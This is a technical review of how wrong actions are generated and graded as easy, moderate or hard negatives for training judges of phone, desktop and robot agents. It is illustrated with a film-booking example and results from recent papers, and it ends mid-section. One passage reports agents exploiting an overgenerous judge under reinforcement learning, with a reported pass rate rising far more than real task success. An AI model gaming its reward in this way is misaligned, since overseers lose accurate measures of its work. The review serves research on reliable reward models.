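# Easy, moderate and hard wrong actions in the training of reward classifiers for AI agents

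## What an action judge does and why it must see wrong actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on something outside itself, such as by tapping and typing on a phone, clicking through desktop software or moving a robot arm. An action judge is a second model that evaluates an action the agent proposes or has just taken. Researchers also call it a reward classifier, a reward model or a critic. It learns from examples of right actions, known as positives, and wrong actions, known as negatives. The choice of negatives matters because, if they are all absurd mistakes, the judge can tell them from the positives without learning what separates a right action from a nearly right one.

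### Steps and verdicts

Agents work in steps, which *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines for agents that operate graphical interfaces. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a history of its previous actions. It responds with an action, which has a type (click, swipe, enter text) and the details that type needs, such as the coordinates of a click. The device executes the action, the screen changes and the next step begins.

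The judge receives everything the agent received, plus the proposed action. In symbols:

J(o | z, u, h) → (j, p)

Here o is the proposed action, z the screen, u the instruction and h the history. The output j is either "correct" or "wrong", and p is the judge's probability for that verdict. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that takes the same inputs and writes out a reason before answering yes or no. The judge assesses each action on its own, because a judge comparing two actions has to choose one even when neither is useful. Other judges return a score between 0 and 1, and their users set a threshold above which an action passes.

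Suppose a user tells a phone agent to book a film for Saturday evening. The cinema app opens on a booking page with Friday selected. The page has a row of dates, a calendar icon, a "Confirm seats" button and a link to the snack menu. The right action is to tap Saturday in the row of dates. Pressing the phone's Home button is an easy negative because it leaves the app, and almost any judge would reject it. Opening the snack menu is a moderate negative because it relates to a cinema visit but doesn't advance the booking. Tapping "Confirm seats" while Friday is still selected is a hard negative because the tap works and every booking includes that step, but the date is wrong. The agent could also correctly reach Saturday through the calendar icon, though few recorded bookings would take that route. This is a hard positive, a right action that looks unusual or resembles a wrong one.

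The judge makes a false acceptance if it passes "Confirm seats" with Friday selected, and a false rejection if it refuses the calendar icon. Its decision boundary is the score at which it switches from refusing to accepting, and shifting that boundary reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer actions that people had labelled right or wrong. With one standard prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 92.3% of the right actions but rejected only 61.6% of the wrong ones. With another prompt, it rejected 86.0% of the wrong actions but accepted only 64.8% of the right ones. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77.7% and 74.9%.

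When a judge gets better at telling right actions from wrong ones, both kinds of error can fall. Under the stricter of those two prompts, the smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted 69.8% of right actions and rejected 72.0% of wrong ones. When Shang and colleagues had the same model group a run's steps by subgoal before judging them, it accepted 87.8% of right actions and rejected 73.9% of wrong ones. Shifting the threshold alone could not have reduced both kinds of error.

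### What people use the verdict for

One use of an action judge is to choose among candidate actions. Wang and colleagues had the agent propose eight actions for each step, and the judge picked the one with the highest probability among those it classified as correct. If it classified none as correct, the agent took its first proposal. On AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, this raised the step success rate of the agent UI-TARS 1.5 from 55.8% to 64.5% when the judge was given only the overall goal. Rejecting a correct action does little harm here as long as the judge accepts another correct one.

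Blocking an action before it runs leaves less room for error. Wang and colleagues argue for it because a single mistaken click can be irreversible. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends checking afterwards by default, because its method of scoring an action in advance requires a prediction of the next screen, whereas a later check can compare the real screens before and after. A later check is enough when the agent can undo its mistake, such as opening the snack menu, but not when it has already paid for Friday tickets.

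The measured gains from blocking are modest. Wu and colleagues made UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open agent, propose a new action whenever their judge refused one, with at most three attempts. Success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the agent tended to do worse than with no judge. Wu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate verdicts about the elements on the screen, which led the agent into error states.

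Judges also shape what an agent learns, most simply by filtering its training data. Wu and colleagues collected 10,000 phone actions from two open agents and used them to train another model. That model solved 12.07% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, when trained on all the actions, and 15.52% when trained only on those their judge had approved.

A judge can also supply the reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, and training shifts it towards whatever earned a high reward. That reward usually comes from the end of the run and applies equally to every step, useful or not. Shang and colleagues added a judge's score for each step. On tasks from three desktop applications, their agent succeeded 22.6% of the time before training, 30.4% after training on outcomes alone and 34.5% with the step scores added. How the scores enter the reward seems to matter.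 *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) normally adds the average step score to the reward for the whole run. When it also credited each step with its own score, success fell by 3.4 points on average for one agent and barely changed for another.

False acceptances are especially harmful in this setting. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the training problem for robots as a search for the agent parameters φ that maximise E[R(observations; task)], where R is the judge's score and the observations are what the robot's sensors record while the agent acts. Success enters that expression only through R, so the agent drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. Wan and colleagues measured this drift over 75 training steps with an existing judge, CUAJudge, as the reward. The pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but by 5.1 according to OSWorld's own checking scripts.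 With their own judge, the two figures were 13.7 and 9.5. Some of the gap may come from errors in the scripts. When a person rechecked 71 runs on which rule-based checks and a model judge disagreed, they found the model right on 48.

### Why wrong actions are scarce

Records of computer use contain few mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that the public datasets are mostly expert demonstrations, in which nearly every action is correct. In robotics, a failed attempt takes up real time and can endanger the hardware, and according to Tian and colleagues, dataset builders usually filter out the failures they do record.

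Judges that have not learned from real robot failures can reward wrong actions. Tian and colleagues tested three current reward models for robots, which relied instead on successes, artificial failures or general web data. In one trial, a robot had to lift a lid and set it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. The models also ranked pairs of attempts, a task where guessing would agree with people 50% of the time. They agreed with people 72 to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% on using tools.

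Harder tasks alone might explain that decline, but Tian and colleagues also found that adding negative examples helped. When they put videos of real failures, with descriptions, in one model's prompt, its accuracy improved by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, only examples with moment-by-moment scores produced a gain, of roughly 10%. Written descriptions alone had almost no effect.

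Agents fail often, but a verdict on a whole run does not identify which steps were wrong, as Wan and colleagues note. Suppose the film agent opens the cinema app, confirms seats for Friday and then enters the user's correct email address. The booking is wrong, but the first and third steps were fine. Marking all three as wrong would teach the judge to reject valid actions, and such mislabelled negatives are a constant risk in building these training sets. Successful runs have the opposite problem, because they can contain redundant steps.

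Finding the faulty step is hard even for someone looking for it. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 204 failed OSWorld runs to find the earliest step that introduced a new causal error, which can come well before any visible failure. Two annotators, who recorded their answers separately, named the same step in 85.8% of the runs. Automatic debuggers found the agreed step in about 17 to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the set of runs, and in 21 to 29% on the largest set.

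Wrong steps are also a minority among the steps an agent takes. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 278 runs, chosen because their outcomes were hard to judge, and had people label every step. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps are errors. A judge that rejected one in ten correct steps would reject roughly as many correct steps as there are errors in the benchmark. Because errors are scarce, developers create many of their negative examples themselves, and they have to decide how similar these should be to the right action.

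### Near and distant negatives

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) illustrates why closeness matters with a two-dimensional drawing of two classes of points that only a complicated boundary can separate. If the sample has systematic gaps, a much simpler boundary fits it, and test data with the same gaps will not reveal the error. Filling every gap is infeasible, so the paper proposes adding new examples in a small region around one existing point and checking whether the boundary is correct there. The paper proposes this for testing, but the same geometry applies to training.

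In such a drawing of the film booking, the horizontal position x is how much an action looks like part of a booking, and the vertical position y is how well it fits the date the user asked for. The coordinates below are invented, and the last three columns show the results of applying three possible boundaries to them.

| Action | Label | x | y | Accept if x > 0.5 | Accept if x + y > 1.5 | Accept if y > 0.5 |
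|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press Home | wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Open the snack menu | wrong | 0.4 | 0.1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| "Confirm seats" with Friday selected | wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | **false acceptance** | refuse | refuse |
| Tap Saturday | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | accept | accept | accept |
| Tap the calendar icon | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | accept | **false rejection** | accept |

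A judge trained only on Home and Saturday can ignore the date, because any cut-off on x between 0.1 and 0.9 separates the two. Adding the snack menu narrows that range to between 0.4 and 0.9, but the judge can still ignore the date. "Confirm seats" has the same x as tapping Saturday, so no cut-off on x can separate them, and the judge has to use y. Several boundaries still fit all three negatives and the Saturday tap. One of them, x + y > 1.5, wrongly rejects the calendar icon, so the judge needs that hard positive to rule it out.

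*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves a version of this for world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will develop. The classifier must determine whether one state is reachable from another within h steps. For two states Δ steps apart in the same recording, the label is yes if h is at least Δ and no if h is smaller. If every same-recording pair in the training set has a large enough h, and all the negatives pair states from different recordings, a classifier can fit every label by checking whether the two states share a recording, without using h. If the training set also includes one of the same-recording pairs with too small an h, any classifier that fits both of that pair's labels must depend on h.

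The date in the film example corresponds to h. "Confirm seats" is right with Saturday selected and wrong with Friday selected, so a judge that fits both labels cannot ignore the date. The proof covers only classifiers that fit the labels they were given. It does not show that a real judge will apply what it learned to other apps, or to conditions other than dates. *MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a trained judge making this mistake by accepting a tap on "Confirm Seat Selection" although the screening date did not match the instruction.

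Training on hard negatives forces a judge to use the detail that makes an action right or wrong. But because hard negatives closely resemble right actions, the judge may learn to reject both. It is an open question whether this training makes a judge better at telling right actions from wrong ones without making it reject more right actions.

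## Sorting wrong actions into three grades

Li and colleagues grade wrong actions as easy, moderate or hard for MagicGUI-RMS, a system that the phone maker Honor built to judge its own phone agent. The system has two judges. The domain judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that handles text and images, fine-tuned on the graded examples. It gives a verdict with a reason and proposes a replacement for any action it rejects. The general judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reviews the domain judge's verdicts and gets no extra training.

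### Where each grade comes from

The source data consists of about 39,000 human-annotated steps of phone use from 9,890 recorded tasks. Each step pairs an instruction and a screen with the right action, such as the tap on Saturday in the film booking. Li and colleagues use three procedures to produce wrong actions from these steps, and grade each wrong action by the procedure that produced it.

Hard negatives come from Honor's own agent, MagicGUI. It proposes an action for the instruction and screen, and fixed rules compare the proposal with the annotated action:

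- The type must match. A swipe fails if the annotated action is a tap.
- The position must fall inside a valid region of the screen. A tap on "Confirm seats" fails because it lands outside the Saturday button.
- The meaning must match. If the step calls for typing "Saturday" into a search box, typing "Sunday" fails.

A proposal that passes all three rules becomes a positive. One that breaks any of them becomes a hard negative.

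Moderate negatives come from other developers' open-source agents, which are given the same instruction and screen. An action becomes a moderate negative if the agent's intention was wrong, as when it opens the snack menu. If the agent aimed for Saturday but tapped just beside it, the intention was right, so the procedure moves the tap onto the button and keeps the result as a positive. The same near miss by MagicGUI would count as a hard negative.

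Easy negatives come from disrupting successful recordings in one of two ways. Instruction substitution replaces the instruction with a related one that calls for different operations, such as "find out how to get to the cinema". MagicGUI then opens the map, which is wrong for someone who wanted to book a film. Trajectory stitching joins pieces of two different tasks, such as the start of the film booking and the end of a food order. The agent may then pursue the wrong goal and look for a burger.

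The finished set has 38,909 positives and 34,013 negatives, and nobody had to label the new examples by hand. Wrong actions make up 47% of the set, compared with about 9% of the steps in Wan and colleagues' benchmark of real runs.

Grading by procedure is attractive mainly because it takes little effort, but the grade can differ greatly from the real difficulty. Suppose the substituted instruction is "book a film for Friday evening", and MagicGUI correctly taps "Confirm seats" with Friday selected. Paired with the original request for Saturday, this action is the hard negative from the film example, yet it is graded easy because the easy procedure produced it. Conversely, if MagicGUI presses Home, an obvious mistake, the action is graded hard because it breaks the rule on action type.

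The position rule has a worse problem with the calendar icon, which lies outside the Saturday button. Unless the valid region includes the icon, the rule labels a correct action as wrong and grades it hard. Such errors would put mislabelled negatives in the grade meant to teach the judge the finest distinctions.

### Accuracy by grade

Li and colleagues report the percentage of test cases that each judge got right, divided into easy, moderate and hard:

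| Judge | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 74.3 | 58.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o, the general judge | 87.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 |
| Domain judge | 93.1 | 97.3 | 66.7 |
| Domain and general judges together | 93.6 | 96.1 | 68.0 |
| Domain judge with knowledge of app procedures | 97.7 | 99.3 | 96.1 |

All six models tested without special training did worse on moderate cases than on easy ones, and worse again on hard ones. The three grades therefore match how difficult the cases are for off-the-shelf models.

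Training raised the domain judge's score by 37.2 points on hard cases and 39.2 on moderate ones, which became the grade it scored highest on. One possible reason is that moderate negatives come from other agents, which may have recognisable habits, such as where on a button they tap. A judge could learn to recognise these habits without learning what makes an action wrong. The repaired positives come from the same agents, which limits this shortcut, but the repair also changes their coordinates. The published results can't rule the shortcut out.

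Adding the general judge made little difference to the averages. It did catch the wrong-date seat confirmation that the domain judge had let through.

The test also includes 21 apps that are not in the training data. On hard cases, the domain judge scored 63.0% in these apps and 68.3% in apps from the training data, so most of what it learned carried over to new apps.

### Missing information or a blurred boundary

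After training, the largest improvement on hard cases came from giving the domain judge explicit knowledge of how procedures in the apps work. Its error rate on hard cases fell from 33.3% to 3.9%. The gain was larger in unfamiliar apps (33.5 points) than in familiar ones (27.6 points). This is consistent with the judge having lacked facts about the apps, since training could have supplied some of those facts only for the apps it included.

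A hard negative can give the judge exactly the same inputs as a right action. For example, in two invented cinema apps, the user has tapped Saturday and the button is highlighted. The first app changes the date immediately. The second keeps Friday until the user also taps "Apply", and nothing on the screen or in the history shows this. "Confirm seats" is now right in the first app and wrong in the second, but no decision boundary can separate the two cases because the judge's inputs are identical.

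The best probability the judge can give for such a case is the share of right actions among the examples that look like it:

p = right / (right + wrong)

With 8 right and 2 wrong examples, p is 0.8, and a judge with a threshold of 0.5 accepts them all, including the 2 wrong ones. Suppose a developer notices these false acceptances and adds 10 more wrong examples of the same kind. Now p is 8/20, or 0.4, and the judge refuses everything, including the 8 right actions. The extra hard negatives have only replaced false acceptances with false refusals. Adding to the judge's input the fact that the second app needs "Apply" makes the two cases distinguishable, so the judge can get both right.

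Some common agent errors are of this kind. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists neglected prerequisites among its 12 error types, with the example of typing before selecting the search field. Whether that fails depends on the app, since some apps put the cursor in the field automatically. Confirming seats for Friday is a different kind of mistake, because the date is on the screen and a judge that misses it needs to learn to check for it.

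A milder form of the same remedy produced much smaller gains. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) left the judge models unchanged and gave them explicit criteria for deciding whether a whole run had succeeded. The criteria were a checklist for the type of task and at most two checks taken from the user's instruction. They were meant to catch errors like one in the code editor VS Code, where the agent was asked to set the line length to 50 but entered 50 in a related setting.

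Accuracy averaged 86.7% across eight judge models, compared with 85.0% for an earlier method called ZeroGUI and 82.7% for another called OS-Themis. Both kinds of error were lower than with ZeroGUI, which is encouraging. False rejections fell from 15.1% to 13.5% of successful runs, and the published figures imply that false acceptances fell from about 15% to 13% of failed runs. Compared with OS-Themis, false rejections fell from 24.5% to 13.5%, but false acceptances rose from about 10% to 13%. Xiong and colleagues also changed which screenshots the judge saw, so the criteria may not account for all of the improvement.

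Their criteria mostly spell out what the instruction already implies. Knowledge of app procedures can add facts that are neither in the instruction nor on the screen. This may be why it helped Li and colleagues so much more, but the two tests are too different to establish that.

The jump to 96.1% may also come from how the actions were labelled, which was by comparing them with recorded ones. If the description of a procedure follows the same route as the recording, the judge can infer from it which action the test counts as right. For the film booking, a description that begins "tap the date in the row" would help the judge reject "Confirm seats", but it could also make the judge more likely to reject the calendar icon, which is a right action too. Accuracy against the labels would then rise even though the judge rejected more right actions.

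### What the three columns measure

Li and colleagues describe their grades inconsistently. When they explain the procedures, they class mismatches between tasks as easy negatives and wrong intentions as moderate ones. When they summarise the finished set, they class explicit errors of intention as easy and mismatches between tasks as moderate. An engineer reproducing the grades would have to choose between the two versions.

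The hard column is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of hard cases to long tasks and logical constraints, and they list the set's difficulty levels separately from its types of example. The column might therefore contain both right and wrong actions from difficult tasks. A right action late in a long booking would then count as hard, and an absurd action at the same point might too.

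The hard cases probably consist mostly of wrong actions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, got only 7.6% of these cases right, probably because it accepted nearly all the wrong actions. If half of the actions were right and half were wrong, guessing would score 50%. A model could then get as low as 7.6% only by refusing about 85% or more of the right actions and accepting about 85% or more of the wrong ones, which would be bizarre. This inference assumes that the score depends only on the verdict. The same figures are labelled a success rate in some of the tables, and if a judge also had to propose the right replacement, a low score would be weaker evidence that most of the actions were wrong.

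If the hard cases are mostly wrong actions, then 66.7% is roughly the share of them that the domain judge rejected. A judge that rejected every action would score close to 100%. The missing false-rejection rate is therefore a serious gap, especially because the training penalised false acceptances more heavily than false rejections. The jump to 96.1% could likewise come from a better understanding of the apps, a greater tendency to reject actions, or both.

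The results also don't show that the grades themselves caused the improvement. The ablations, experiments that remove or add one part of a system, compare the two judges and test the added knowledge of procedures, but none leaves out a grade. Perhaps 34,013 negatives from a single procedure would have worked as well. To settle this, researchers would need to train two versions of the domain judge, one with hard negatives and one with the same number of easier ones, and separately count how many right actions each rejects. They would also need a separate count for right actions that depart from the recording, such as the calendar icon.

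Finally, the test cases come from the same pipeline as the training cases. The test includes new screens from 21 unfamiliar apps, but the same rules determine which actions count as right. If those rules wrongly mark alternative routes as errors, a judge that has learned the same mistake is scored as correct.

### Four ways to define difficulty

Developers can grade a wrong action by how they made it, by how the environment responds to it, by human judgement, or by the score a current judge gives it. The table applies all four methods to the film booking. The scores in the last column are invented. Scores below 0.2 count as easy and those above 0.7 as hard.

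| Action | How it was made | Environment's response | Human judgement | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press Home | Honor's agent broke the rule on type: hard | Works, but belongs to another task: hard | Unrelated: easy | 0.02: easy |
| Tap Friday again | Honor's agent broke the rule on position: hard | Nothing happens: easy | Related, but no progress: hard | 0.50: moderate |
| "Confirm seats" with Friday selected | Came from an instruction to book Friday: easy | Works, but belongs to another task: hard | Related, but no progress: hard | 0.85: hard |
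| Tap the calendar icon | Honor's agent left the recorded route: hard | Opens the calendar: not an error | Right: no grade | 0.90: hard, if the set marks it wrong |

Grading by how an action was made needs no extra work, because the developer knows which procedure produced it. The grade also stays the same when the judge changes, which makes it easy to keep the proportion of each grade in a training set fixed. But the grade describes how hard the example was meant to be, and as the table shows, one procedure can produce both absurd and subtle mistakes.

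Wrong actions can also be graded by the environment's response, which anyone can check by repeating the action. *CWM* (Banerjee, 2026) does this in a text simulation of school science experiments, where an action with no effect is easy, one that the simulator rejects is moderate, and one that is valid in another task but unsuitable in this one is hard. This method suits a judge that predicts whether an action will work, but it suits the film booking less well because the booking system would accept the serious mistake and carry it out.

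The simulator's response was also a poor guide to how difficult a case is for a model. Before training, Banerjee's model put the right action first in 86% of the hard cases and only 69% of the moderate ones, although random guessing did slightly better on the moderate ones. After training, the hard cases were harder for it than the moderate ones. The model has to decide before the simulator responds, so even an obvious refusal may be hard to predict.

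People can judge how an action relates to what the user wanted. For the phone-screen benchmark in *Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators decided whether each candidate action advances the task. They then judged how efficient the action is if it does, or how closely related to the task it is if it doesn't. The majority decided the label. When the annotators disagreed, the team ran the action in a phone emulator to see whether it made progress, and a senior annotator made the final decision. Judging whether an action is right separately from how close it is protects valid but unusual actions, which would otherwise look like excellent hard negatives.

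Of the benchmark's 15,928 wrong candidates, 82% have nothing to do with the task, so a developer who picks wrong buttons at random from ordinary screens will get mostly easy negatives.

Human grading is expensive, and people and models sometimes find different things difficult. Banerjee's untrained model did no better than guessing on single-word changes such as "heat the water" to "cool the water", which people find easy to spot.

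A judge's score for a wrong action directly measures how hard that action is for the judge. If it gives "Confirm seats" a probability of 0.85 when Friday is selected, that action is hard for this judge, whatever anyone expected. Search engine researchers grade documents in much the same way. In legal search, *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026) takes the documents that a model ranks highest, leaves out the known right answers, and labels ranks 1 to 50 as hard, 51 to 150 as medium and 151 to 300 as easy. These grades are relative, so even an "easy" document ranks in the top 300. They also go out of date, because a wrong document that the model ranks highly now may rank lower after more training.

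Using several judges makes the grade depend less on the quirks of one. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) applies this to code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program. Three language models judge each wrong completion, and its fool rate is the share that call it correct. The rate might range from 0% for an invented function with an obviously fake name to 100% for a subtle error. Cases on which the judges disagreed produced the largest gain per training example. The model trained in that study writes code and learned only from the right completions, with the fool rate used to select which gaps to include. The study did not test whether an action judge would benefit in the same way.

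Under any score, a wrong action can look the same as a right one that was mislabelled. If every judge accepts an action that the training set marks as wrong, the action may be extremely deceptive, or the label may be mistaken. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes the training of a phone agent whose developers sort training items by how often the current model gets them right in eight attempts. They treat items with eight successes as easy and those with one to seven as the most useful. Items with no successes may be mislabelled or too hard for the model, so the developers re-examine them before any use.

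*CA-HNM* (2026), another paper on search, separates three questions about a candidate: whether a model finds it hard to reject, whether anyone has marked it as right, and whether it breaks an explicit rule of the domain. The usual way of collecting hard negatives checks only that the model's score is high and that nobody has marked the candidate as right. In the film booking, "Confirm seats" and the calendar icon both meet those conditions, but only "Confirm seats" breaks a rule of the task.

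## Producing plausible wrong actions

A developer who makes a wrong action on purpose knows which task rule it breaks, whereas someone searching an agent's runs for wrong actions has to work that out for every step. But manufactured mistakes may differ from the ones agents really make, and a reward classifier can learn to tell the two apart. Each method also has its own typical labelling errors.

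### Corrupting a correct step by rule

The most direct procedure alters a recorded step so that it becomes a typical agent error. Wu and colleagues built the training set for their judge, OS-Oracle, in this way, which spared them from having to judge every step of real runs. They identified four common failings of computer-use agents and wrote rules to reproduce each one:

- **Failed operations.** Agents often miss small changes on the screen. The rules insert typing before the click that activates a text field, repeat a click that has already worked, or add pointless scrolling.
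- **Failure to recover.** Agents often carry on after landing on an unexpected screen. The rules find another recording with a very similar screen and insert its next step into the run, as if the agent had strayed there. Every action except "back" then counts as wrong.
- **Mistimed endings.** The rules cut a run short and add an action that declares the task finished, or they add further actions after the task is complete.
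- **Wrong elements.** The rules keep the type of action but move it to another part of the screen. Software detects the buttons and other interactive elements, and the rules pick at most one wrong element from each quarter of the screen.

In the film booking, these rules could make the agent type an email address before selecting the field, or declare the booking finished before payment. The last rule could also produce the tap on "Confirm seats" while Friday is selected. But it picks elements by location, so many of the actions it produces will be easy negatives.

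Wu and colleagues applied the rules to seven public datasets and obtained 150,667 negatives to go with 162,760 positives. About 58% of the examples come from phones, 23% from desktops and 19% from the web. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each label, and the team discarded any example where GPT-4o's verdict contradicted the label. This check is weak for negatives because the prompt already described the error.

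The typical flaw of this procedure is that it applies the rule without checking whether the changed step is wrong. Moving the tap from Saturday to the calendar icon fits the wrong-element rule, but the new action is right. Closing an unexpected pop-up with its X button can be as good a recovery as pressing "back". Even a repeated click can be right, as when someone taps "+" twice to buy two extra tickets, although Wu and colleagues repeat only the clicks they consider eligible.

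*VisCritic* gives an idea of how often automatic labels are wrong. Its judge compares the screens before and after an action, so some of its negatives pair the screens with a different action from the same run, or replace the second screen with one from another run. Each negative is labeled with an error type based on how it was made. In a check of 500 cases, these types matched the manual annotation 81.4% of the time, though a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the action was right.

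### Keeping the steps and changing the instruction

Pairing a successful run with an instruction it doesn't carry out turns it into an example of failure. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, use such pairs to train a judge that watches a whole run as a video, with one frame per step, and decides whether it fulfilled the instruction. They show OpenAI's GPT-5.2 part of a recording and ask for an instruction that would make sense in the same app but that the recording doesn't carry out. GPT-5.2 also explains the mismatch and names the step where it becomes evident. People then check the results, and all the examples in an audited subset passed.

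Given a recording of someone booking a film for Friday, GPT-5.2 might write the instruction "book a film for Saturday evening". Paired with this new instruction, the action "Confirm seats" becomes a hard negative. A less similar instruction would make it an easier one.

The flaw appears when a developer wants labels for individual steps, because some steps in a wrong run are still right. It helps to leave out the steps before the mismatch is clear, but later steps can also be right.

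Song and colleagues used this method on about 30,000 recorded demonstrations, so that half of the resulting examples were wrong. They added 23,000 runs by 30 agents on OSWorld tasks, and 68% of those runs were real failures. The table compares their judge with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they trained it from. The rates for wrong runs are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, given that about half of the test runs were right.

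| Test runs | Source of the wrong runs | Right runs accepted, before and after training | Wrong runs rejected, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | Real failures | 65% → 78% | 78% → 87% |
| Ubuntu, human recordings | Changed instructions | 45% → 84% | 93% → 84% |
| Mac and Windows | Changed instructions | 43% → 94% | 90% → 84% |
| Android | Changed instructions | 48% → 95% | 81% → 72% |

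Training raised the judge's accuracy by 15 to 22.5 points on the runs with changed instructions and by 11 points on the real agent runs, but both kinds of error fell only on the real agent runs. On the runs with changed instructions, the judge accepted far more right runs but also more wrong ones. The untrained model had rejected more than half of the successful demonstrations, and training mostly corrected that.

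Song and colleagues did not train a version without the changed instructions, so the results don't show what those instructions contributed. The improvement on real failures may have come from the real failures in the training set.

### Making a small edit to a good run

An edit can also be small enough that the run still looks good. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligning Agents via Planning* for Plan-RewardBench, a test of 1,171 pairs of runs in which a judge picks the better one. The agents in these runs call software tools, such as a cinema's booking service, and report back to the user. A language model takes a high-scoring run and introduces one fault into the agent's messages. It must keep the style similar and leave the recorded tool calls and their results unchanged.

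Suppose the user first asks for Friday and then switches to Saturday. The agent's closing message refers to Saturday in the original run, but in the edited run it still treats Friday as the user's choice. Wang and colleagues discard an edit if it changes the user's request, contradicts the tool results by accident, or alters the length or format enough to reveal which run was edited. Separate judge models must then confirm which run is better.

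The pairs are difficult for judges. The best judge tested picked the better run 70.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, small edits account for at most 22% of the runs behind the benchmark, and 70% are unedited agent runs, so the score is weak evidence about edits in particular. Wang and colleagues say the pairs can also be used to train judges, but they published no such experiment, so it is unknown whether training on these edits would help.

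For an action judge, the main weakness is that the edit changes what the agent tells the user but not what it does. The judge in the film example has to be trained on wrong taps. If the editing model changed a tap or a tool call, the rest of the recording would no longer match it, and the developer would have to rerun the task from that point.

### Using a later step too early

In a recording of the film booking, "Confirm seats" comes after the tap on Saturday. Presenting it before that tap, while Friday is still selected, gives the hard negative from the film example, and nobody has to invent a wrong action. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, apply this idea to judges of written mathematical solutions, in a method called PRISM. In their example, writing down the final root of a quadratic equation is correct at the end of the solution,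 but they count it as wrong before the intermediate simplifications. PRISM increased their training set from about 26,000 pairs of right and wrong steps to about 220,000, without new human labels.

Two of the judges that Agrawal and colleagues trained differ mainly in whether the training set includes these early steps. Both learned from pairs of steps and saw easier pairs first. The judge trained with the early steps accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, compared with 60.6% for the other judge, but it also rejected more right steps (12.7%, compared with 7.2%). The published precision implies that about 14% of the test steps were wrong, so per 1,000 steps, adding the early steps prevented about 19 false acceptances and caused about 47 false rejections. Some of this change may come from the much larger training set.

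Agrawal and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile because an agent that loses a correct step can usually find another one. That argument is weaker when a judge blocks actions in an app where only one route works.

The procedure assumes that the order of the steps matters. On a booking page with everything in one form, a user can enter an email address before or after choosing the date, so moving that step earlier would produce a mislabelled negative. Moving a step can also make the mistake too obvious. The payment button may not be on the page with the dates, so the judge could reject the tap without considering the order. For phone and computer agents, a developer would want to move later steps whose button is already visible and which depend on something the agent hasn't done yet.

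### Collecting an agent's real mistakes

Wrong actions can also come from agents, which ensures that they are mistakes an agent makes. Sun and colleagues collected them for BBCritic, a judge that scores an action by how closely its numerical representation matches that of the instruction. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed 64 actions for each recorded step. Any proposal that differed from the recorded action became a negative example, which left about 25 per step.

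They compared these negatives with ones the judge picked itself. A partly trained BBCritic ranked the wrong elements on each screen, and the highest-scoring ones became its hard negatives. Both versions continued training from the same partly trained judge and used 16 hard negatives per example.

| Source of hard negatives | Right action ranked first (Recall@1) | Right action in the top five | Inefficient right action ranked above a related wrong one |
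|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own highest-ranked errors | 60.5% | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Actions sampled from another model | 66.2% | 75.1% | 51.2% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to the novelty of the sampled errors. The judge had already trained on the screen elements it was ranking, so selecting the hardest of them gave it little new to learn. The sampled actions included mistakes from outside that pool. The comparison therefore doesn't count against ranking itself, and a judge that ranked a fresh collection of sampled actions might do just as well, or better.

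The last column is the most relevant to hard positives such as the calendar icon. Guessing would score 50% there, so neither source taught the judge to prefer an unusual right action to a plausible wrong one. The sampled negatives did improve its choice of the best action.

The way Sun and colleagues label sampled actions may be partly responsible. This method, like the rules in Li and colleagues' pipeline, can label a valid alternative such as the calendar icon as a negative. Sun and colleagues note that a stronger model produces negatives closer to the recorded action. A stronger model will probably also find more valid alternatives, so a better sampler could produce more mislabelled negatives.

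*VisCritic* takes some of its negatives from failed runs. It estimates where a failed run departs from the most similar successful one and labels the steps after that point as wrong. This catches the consequences of an error, but it also mislabels any useful step that the agent takes afterwards. The published ablations remove parts of the model but don't vary the sources of negatives, so how much these negatives help is unknown.

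### Good labels and varied errors

Wu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about real mistakes. They trained two judges on the same 50,000 positives, adding 50,000 of their rule-made negatives for the first judge and 50,000 negatives identified by GPT-4o for the second. They tested both judges on 738 actions proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, half of them right. People labelled the actions as right or wrong, accepting valid departures from the recording.

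The model's accuracy was 58.3% before training, 60.0% after training on the rule-made negatives and 55.4% after training on the GPT-4o negatives. The gap between the two sources is 34 of the 738 actions. The rule-made negatives improved on the untrained model by only 13 actions, so their benefit at this scale was small.

The published accuracy and F1 scores show how many right and wrong actions each judge classified correctly. The last two rows give the results for judges trained on the full set.

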